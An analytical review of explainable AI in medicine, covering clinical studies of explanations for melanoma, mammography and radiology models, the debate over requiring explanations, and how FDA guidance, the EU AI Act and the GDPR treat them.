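Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built an explainable AI system to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Its network detects characteristics such as grey patterns and thick branched lines, and the system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics. The display names the characteristics found and outlines them on the photograph.

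The step from characteristics to diagnosis is as easy to read as a points score, but the step from pixels to characteristics is still a black box. The network might report a grey pattern because of a surgeon's ink mark. To discourage this, Chanda and colleagues trained it so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps matched regions that dermatologists had outlined. The heatmaps were then 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4 times for an ordinary network. They take this as evidence that their model relies less on surrounding artefacts. That may be true, but the heatmaps don't prove it, because the training rewarded them for being in the right place.

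The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81%, against 80% for the ordinary network. The test showed no loss of accuracy from making the model interpretable, but with only 200 lesions it can't rule out a loss of a few percentage points. The main drawback was the labour required, because 14 dermatologists had to annotate 3,611 images.

The follow-up study suggests that the original model's loss of accuracy was larger than it looked. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report that the model did not generalise well enough because it could learn only from annotated images. They added a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly and can learn from images without annotations. On images like those used for training, the new model scored 86.5% and an ordinary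 network scored 83.6%. On images from another clinic, the new model scored 76.9% and the ordinary network 77.1%.

But the explanation had been trustworthy because the diagnosis followed from the named characteristics, and the team gave that up to improve accuracy. The network could now diagnose melanoma for one reason and list characteristics that played no part in the diagnosis.

Both models have been tested in large studies with clinicians. In the 2024 study, clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The gain from adding explanations could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63.0% without.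 That difference could also be due to chance, but it is concerning that explanations increased trust without clearly improving accuracy.

In the 2025 study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, and their accuracy rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them (P = 0.013), or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked better this time partly because the display showed only the characteristic predicted with the most confidence. But everyone diagnosed the images without explanations first, then saw them again in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. As the researchers argue, doctors may not remember individual images for that long, but practice could still explain some of the gain, as in the fetal-age study.

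The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Without explanations, the dermatologists looked at an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed with the model and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. Disagreement seems to make doctors look more closely whether or not they see explanations.

### Similar cases

A prototype model compares parts of a new case with examples stored during training, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds the results. Suppose part of a mammogram has a similarity of 0.9 to a stored spiky edge, which has a weight of 2, and 0.2 to a stored smooth edge, which has a weight of −1. The score for cancer is 1.8 − 0.2, or 1.6, and a radiologist can look at both stored examples. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) applies this approach to patient records.

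The sum is readable, but a network computes the similarities in it. The network may score two patches as similar because they have the same brightness, while the radiologist assumes that it matched their edges. Other systems use an ordinary black-box model and then search for past cases that resemble the new one. These cases are a post-hoc explanation and may not have influenced the prediction.

There is little clinical evidence for either interpretable models or other kinds of explanation. The fetal-age study by Nicolson and colleagues used prototypes and found an average improvement that could be due to chance. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, showing lay people similar images made them follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

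### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the patient's data that would alter the prediction, such as "the risk would be below 30% if creatinine were 1.1 instead of 1.9". Software finds the change by running the model on altered versions of the record. The explanation is exactly true of the model, so Rudin's objection does not apply, but there may be many such changes, and the software must select which to display.

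A doctor could mistake a counterfactual for treatment advice and harm a patient. In the unedited pneumonia model, for example, adding asthma to a patient's record can lower her predicted risk of death. Software can exclude impossible changes, but it can't identify which of the possible ones would help the patient.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff to compare explanations of one prediction, the risk that a patient's heart failure would soon worsen. Most preferred SHAP because they found its chart easy to read. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions, though Haas and colleagues warn that care is needed when using them to choose treatment. A third method, Anchors, gives a short rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same whatever the other factors are. The participants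 found it too superficial.

These interviews recorded opinions about a prototype and did not test whether any of the explanations improved decisions. The best evidence for counterfactuals comes from developers, who found, using altered photographs, that some skin-lesion classifiers responded to the pinkness of the surrounding skin.

### Showing how sure the model is

An uncertainty estimate can help a clinician decide when to doubt the model, although it doesn't give reasons for the prediction. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers often correct their probabilities first. Chanda and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number chosen to make its confidence match its past accuracy. If that number is 2, a log-odds score of 4 becomes 2, and the stated probability falls from 98% to 88%.

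The 2024 melanoma study displayed these corrected figures alongside the explanations. Clinicians' trust in the model averaged 6.95 on a 1-to-10 scale when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain, so they evidently did not use the figure to decide when to trust the model. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly higher when the model was confident (7.82 against 7.69), but a similar, smaller gap had appeared when they couldn't see the figure. The study wasn't designed to test uncertainty separately, and a display that withheld the diagnosis in doubtful cases might have had more effect.

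The correction also depends on data from past patients. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when a patient has a disease that was missing from its training data, and dividing its scores by a fixed number won't reveal the error.

### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can give reasons in ordinary medical prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

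Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The 7.2-point difference is one of the largest benefits any study has reported for an explanation over a prediction alone. Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses were not clearly more accurate than those working alone.

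However, the groups didn't receive the same advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. One extra correct answer in 20 could account for several of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. Accuracy was still higher with the reasoning in a statistical model that adjusted for correctness, so it is unclear whether the reasoning itself helped. Each of these groups had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so differences in skill could also have affected the result.

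Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained errors. Radiologists who were checking the reasoning should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning contained errors.

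GPT-4 is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes would make the advice more useful, but would also give radiologists less practice at noticing when the advice was wrong.

### Did the stated reasons produce the answer?

In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, one model made the diagnosis, and a language model then wrote reasons for it.

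Step-by-step reasoning is a harder case because the language model writes its reasons before the diagnosis and computes each new word from the text so far, so the reasons can influence the answer. But the model may also recognise a disease from the scan at once and then write its textbook signs, whether or not they affected its choice. GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis through incorrect reasoning, which suggests that its answer did not always depend on the reasons it gave.

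Spitzer and colleagues judged whether the reasoning was medically correct, not whether it was faithful to the model's decision. They cite earlier work that found such explanations unfaithful and so of little help in verifying how the model reached an answer.

Researchers could test the faithfulness of a model's stated reasons on medical cases much as they test a heatmap. If GPT-4 attributes a diagnosis to a patient's fever, they can delete the fever from the record and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can also add something that shouldn't determine the diagnosis, such as a referring doctor's mistaken guess. If the model switches to that guess but cites only the scan, its stated reasons omit what changed its answer. A radiologist can still check the stated signs against the scan, which may help her judge the diagnosis, but she can't assume that those signs show how the model reached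 it.

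## Should explanations be required before a model is used on patients?

A hospital or government could ban clinical prediction models that don't explain their output. Most experiments have found that explanations have small or uncertain benefits for clinicians' accuracy and their ability to catch a model's mistakes, so supporters of a ban need another argument. Some expect explanations to improve care in ways those experiments didn't measure. Others think doctors owe patients reasons even if the reasons don't improve anyone's health.

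### The case for testing models instead

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions*, argues that doctors often use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks good evidence that a treatment works is what matters to patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his conclusion that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits offset the risks, but they disagree with him.

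London used the word "lethal" because less accurate models can lead to deaths. Suppose a black-box model detects 95 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable one detects 92. A hospital that insists on the interpretable model will miss three more cancers in every 100, and it needs to show that patients get something in return. Patients may well agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

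A convincing explanation can also be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound at the time. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later compared the drugs with a placebo, and more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply a similar standard to attributions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not that current methods can support a decision about an individual patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise the reason, which is that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the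 case in front of them and so fall back on unjustified intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers validated their models thoroughly.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations give people a false sense of understanding. If they are right, a legal requirement could make matters worse. Developers could comply most cheaply by leaving the black-box model unchanged and adding a SHAP chart or a heatmap. Clinicians would then trust the model more readily, although it would make the same mistakes as before.

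### Is a model like a drug?

London's comparison works best if a good trial result still holds when doctors use the treatment elsewhere. That is often reasonable to assume for drugs, because a lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital and most people's bodies handle it in broadly similar ways. Even if a model's code is the same everywhere, its inputs differ because hospitals use different scanners and keep different records. Baek and colleagues trained four hypoxaemia models on children in Seoul, and the model with the highest AUC there had the lowest of the four in Daejeon.

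A model's performance can also change over time within one hospital. The hospital may replace a scanner or start treating a disease differently, or the developer may release an update. The pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death was right only while hospitals gave asthmatic patients intensive care.

The lithium example also leaves out much of what doctors know about the drug. Nobody is sure why it steadies mood, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it, that some common painkillers make it build up, and that too much is poisonous. They therefore measure its level in patients' blood. The equivalent for a model would be to know which patients and equipment make it unreliable, and to keep checking its accuracy after a hospital starts using it. Attributions may help developers work out why accuracy has fallen, but hospitals can detect the fall without an explanation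 of every prediction. The differences between models and drugs are therefore a much stronger argument for local testing and monitoring than for requiring SHAP or Grad-CAM.

Models differ from drugs in another way, which makes London's standard stricter than it looks. A drug acts on the body directly, while a model's output helps a patient only if someone responds to it well. A high AUC is therefore not equivalent to a successful drug trial. In the 28-hospital trial described earlier, patients whose doctors received warnings of low blood pressure did not have clearly fewer kidney injuries or other complications. Anyone who wants to treat models like drugs should ask for trials of that kind, which few models have been through.

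Cinà and colleagues respond to the drug comparison with a comparison to radiography machines. Hospitals allow only specialists to operate these machines, because someone has to understand how they can fail. This is a fair point about training, but a radiographer understands the machine in general and doesn't receive an explanation of each X-ray.

Some defenders of black-box models compare them with doctors. According to Hatherley and colleagues, these writers point out that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, yet clinicians accept their colleagues' advice. That is true, but a clinician can ask a colleague what he would conclude if the patient had no fever, and the hospital can hold him responsible for his answer. Developers can test a model in a similar way by changing its inputs, but most explanation displays don't let clinicians do so.

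### Why explanations might still improve care

Cinà and colleagues argue that hospitals can demand both thorough trials and explanations, so critics present a false choice. Trials are slow and expensive, often exclude the kinds of patients doctors see in practice, and can quickly go out of date. An explanation might help developers discard a medically implausible model before they spend money on a trial. The evidence on shortcuts supports developers using explanations this way during testing, but it is not a reason to show clinicians an explanation with every prediction.

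Cinà and colleagues distinguish between the explanations clinicians receive for images and for patient records. A heatmap can't show what the model recognised in the highlighted region of an image. An attribution for a patient record may name variables the clinician understands, such as BMI and glucose, so she can consider whether they are sensible reasons for the prediction. She may also notice that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when it worries her, and decide not to trust the prediction for that patient.

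This benefit is plausible, but it doesn't require attribution. A screen that listed the values the model received and marked any that were missing or out of date would reveal many of the same problems, without assigning a familiar variable a misleading share of the prediction.

Cinà and colleagues say that the need for explanations depends on the tool. In their view, software that reconstructs images may not need them, while a tool that predicts complications might if users are supposed to evaluate the reasons for its predictions. They also recommend using a simple, readable model whenever one is available.

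Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate but interpretable model can sometimes lead to better care because of how clinicians respond to algorithms. Experts often reject good advice from an algorithm, particularly when they have seen it make a mistake or consider it opaque, and an accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the doctors at a hospital would miss 300 cases of sepsis a year. A black-box model flags 240 of those cases and an interpretable model flags 210. If doctors act on half of the black-box model's correct alerts, 120 more patients get treatment. If they act on 70% of the interpretable model's correct alerts, 147 do. The interpretable model comes out ahead whenever doctors act on its correct alerts more than a seventh more often. (A full comparison would also have to count the false alarms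 they act on.)

It is unclear whether doctors really behave like this. In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' trust in a model but did not clearly improve the clinicians' accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues have shown that an interpretable model could do better than a more accurate black box. That is enough to reject a blanket preference for accuracy, but they have not shown that interpretable models usually do better in such cases.

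They also argue that developers should build interpretable models if clinicians prefer them, even if the preference is a prejudice, because clinicians won't use the alternative. That would give developers a commercial reason to build them, but it doesn't justify a government forcing them to.

This does little to support the use of SHAP or Grad-CAM. Hatherley and colleagues say that post-hoc explanations are incomplete and add another layer of uncertainty. They also distinguish explaining a judgement from justifying it. A radiologist who disagrees with a prediction might find a heatmap less persuasive than evidence that the model is usually right about similar scans. Like Rudin, whose work they cite, they doubt that interpretable models must always be less accurate.

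London's position is closer to that of Hatherley and colleagues than their language suggests. London objects to simpler models when nobody has shown that their benefits offset their risks, so he could accept one that led to better care in a trial. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black-box models could bring patients substantial benefits. Much of their disagreement is about who must provide the evidence when no trial has compared the two kinds of model.

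### What a patient needs to contest a diagnosis

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to contest a diagnosis made with AI, and that a system is explainable enough if it gives them the information they need to do so. They list four kinds: how the system uses the patient's data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the health professionals.

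If a doctor tells a woman that a lump in her breast is probably benign, partly because of a model's prediction, she might ask whether the model used her earlier mammograms, whether it is less accurate for women with dense breasts, and how often it misses cancers. She might also ask whether a radiologist examined the images independently. The answers could give her good grounds for a second opinion, but she could not get any of them from a Grad-CAM heatmap.

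Ploug and Holm say that contestability demands less than many definitions of explainability and need not reduce accuracy. Their argument is therefore compatible with a black-box model, as long as the developer has tested it properly and the hospital will share the results. It also overlaps with what Ghassemi and colleagues want, because nobody can tell a patient how well a model works for people like her unless someone has measured it.

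An attribution might still help a patient find an error in her record. If her high risk score depended heavily on a diabetes diagnosis recorded by mistake, a list of the factors behind the score could reveal the error. But that list would have to be faithful to the model, and a plain list of her recorded diagnoses would also reveal the error.

### Are reasons owed even if they change nothing?

If patients have a right to understand and contest decisions about their own bodies, there is a reason to require explanations even if they don't improve health. A large trial might find that patients did equally well whether or not doctors could explain a model's predictions, but that would make explanations unnecessary only for someone who judges them solely by their effect on health. Medicine already recognises duties of this kind. For example, a surgeon must tell a patient about the risks of an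 operation even if the conversation has no effect on her recovery.

The two sides fundamentally disagree on this question, and further experiments on accuracy cannot settle it. But the duty to give reasons is stronger in some cases than in others. During an operation, an unconscious patient can't contest a warning about her oxygen level, and she would presumably want the anaesthetist to respond to it quickly. A patient whom a model places low on a transplant waiting list has a stronger claim to an explanation, because the decision puts other people ahead of her, she may have time to challenge it, and the model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether her ranking is fair.

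If a hospital owes a patient an explanation out of respect for her, the explanation has to describe what the model relied on, not just sound plausible. Telling her that the model relied on her kidney function when it actually relied on which hospital she attended would deceive her. People who think patients have a right to explanations therefore have the strongest reason to insist on faithfulness, which post-hoc methods have the most trouble guaranteeing. But someone who cares only about outcomes could accept an unfaithful explanation if a trial showed that it helped.

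The best case for a requirement is therefore limited. A hospital should be able to tell patients how it used a model and how well that model works, and it should give faithful reasons when a model helps to deny someone care. An interpretable model makes this easier, but requiring every model to come with an attribution would do little to achieve any of it.

### US rules on decision-support software

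In the United States, whether clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation helps to determine whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision-support software from that category. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as continuous readings from a monitor.
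2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any one of these conditions can still reach patients, but it remains a device under the FDA's oversight.

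Models that interpret X-rays and scans fail the first condition, so they remain devices even if a heatmap is added. A system like Prescience, the main worked case for explaining predictions to doctors, would fail it too, because it analyses continuous readings from monitors. It would also fail the fourth, because the FDA considers that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements and is meant to guide an immediate response.

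Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical. In the guidance's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains a device, so the model that Brankovic and colleagues studied, which predicts deterioration within eight hours, probably does too.

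The fourth condition matters most for slower decisions based on patient records. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs and how they developed and tested it. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients and how well the software performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected values.

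The guidance does not require an attribution method, and a SHAP chart would not be enough on its own. The chart might help show how the software applied its logic to one patient, which the FDA says will help clinicians understand a recommendation. But it does not show who was in the training data or how often the predictions are wrong. The guidance is not binding, but the fourth condition is law, so developers can use other approaches only if clinicians can still review the basis for the recommendations.

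The rule gives developers an incentive to provide explanations that only look informative, because a developer who persuades the FDA that clinicians can review the software's reasoning may avoid device regulation altogether. The FDA recognises the danger of automation bias and says that some developers may need to run usability tests. These tests should include wrong recommendations and count how many clinicians reject them, rather than only asking clinicians whether they understood the display.

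### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. The three articles most relevant here are Article 13 on transparency, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 86 on explanations of individual decisions. The European Commission publishes their current text.

All three concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the first group covers AI in products that certain other EU laws regulate, if an outside body has to assess the product. Many medical devices are in this group. The second group covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list published by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes pricing health insurance, triaging emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. The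 European Commission gives the example of software that decides who qualifies for an invitation to a screening mammogram.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| Provision | Medical devices | Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|
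| Article 13, transparency | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, human oversight | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, individual explanations | No right, unless the use is also in Annex III | 2 August 2026, but see below |

As of December 2026, neither Article 13 nor Article 14 applies to any clinical model. When they do apply, a model already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where it can limit these articles because other product laws, such as those on medical devices, already give equivalent protection, so the requirements for medical models could shrink before they take effect.

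Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose system has no such features does not have to add SHAP or Grad-CAM to satisfy that clause.

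Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". Attributions could be among those tools, though the article doesn't name any method. The requirement to interpret output correctly ought to count against a misleading attribution, such as a heatmap that hides a model's reliance on chest drains.

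A patient's right to an explanation is much narrower. Under Article 86, people can ask the organisation that used an Annex III system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient might qualify if software gave them low priority in an emergency department, but normally wouldn't if a radiologist used software to diagnose their cancer, because Annex III doesn't list ordinary diagnosis.

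It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives no separate date for Article 86.

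An attribution would meet only part of the duty under Article 86. Suppose a triage nurse sees a model's score, examines the patient and confirms a low priority. The attribution's list of factors might describe how the model reached the score, but the patient is also entitled to know what part the score played in the decision. To explain that, the hospital would have to describe what the nurse did.

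### EU data-protection law

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to refer mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

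In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

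The ruling could matter to a patient if, for example, a health insurer's software rejected her application automatically. It will help hospital patients less often, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. However, the line between automated and human decisions is not entirely clear. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. A hospital whose doctors almost always followed a model's recommendation might face the same argument. If neither the GDPR nor Article 86 applies, national laws on informed consent may still require the doctor to explain her own decision.

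The Court did not require any particular method of explanation. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, which a list of SHAP values doesn't provide. If an insurer sent a rejected applicant her SHAP values, she would learn which factors counted most under one method of dividing the score, but not what would have led to a different decision.
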